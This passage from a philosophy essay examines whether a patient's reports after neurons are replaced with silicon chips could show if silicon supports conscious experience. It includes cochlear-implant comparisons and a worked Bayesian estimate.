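The same problem affected Joe, the half-silicon basketball fan, but Chalmers could appeal to how strange Joe's mistake would be. Schneider wants the patient's report itself to serve as evidence, and a doubter who expects the same report from a conscious patient and an unconscious one learns nothing from hearing it.

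A report that something *has* changed is more informative, because it shows that the operation altered some signal that affects speech. If the chip was the only change, its outputs must differ from those of the neurons it replaced, but that wouldn't show that silicon can't support experience. New users of cochlear implants often say that voices sound mechanical, and the usual explanation is that the implant provides too little detail, not that metal electrodes are the wrong material for hearing. Likewise, if a patient says that colors have vanished, the chip may be leaving out a signal the rest of the brain needs.

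The patient might sincerely report a loss that hadn't happened, because a faulty chip could disturb the processes that produce judgments about color while leaving the experience unchanged. Behavioral tests could narrow this down. If the patient could no longer tell red from green, the chip would be failing at ordinary vision. If the patient sorted colors perfectly but insisted on seeing only gray, that would fit what Brownstein predicts for an unconscious circuit. Even then, the chip might be sending good signals to the regions that sort colors and bad ones to the regions that describe them.

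Engineers would then correct the bad signals and repeat the test. After enough corrections the patient would say that the colors were back, whether the engineers had restored the experience or only the report. Repeated failures would suggest that neurons do something hard to copy, which would be more troubling for people who think silicon can replace them. A critic would still need to show that this missing process mattered for experience itself and not only for how neurons affect one another.

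The test can still provide some evidence if engineers deliberately leave something out of the chip. Suppose a researcher assigns a 50 percent probability to the hypothesis that color experience depends on the brain's electric field and that losing the experience would affect speech. Engineers install a chip that copies only synaptic signals. The researcher thinks the patient has an 80 percent chance of reporting a change if the hypothesis is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false. If the patient reports no change, the probability of the hypothesis should fall to about 18 percent. If the chip also reproduced all the field's effects on other neurons, the patient would report no change whether or not the hypothesis was true, so the probability should stay at 50 percent.
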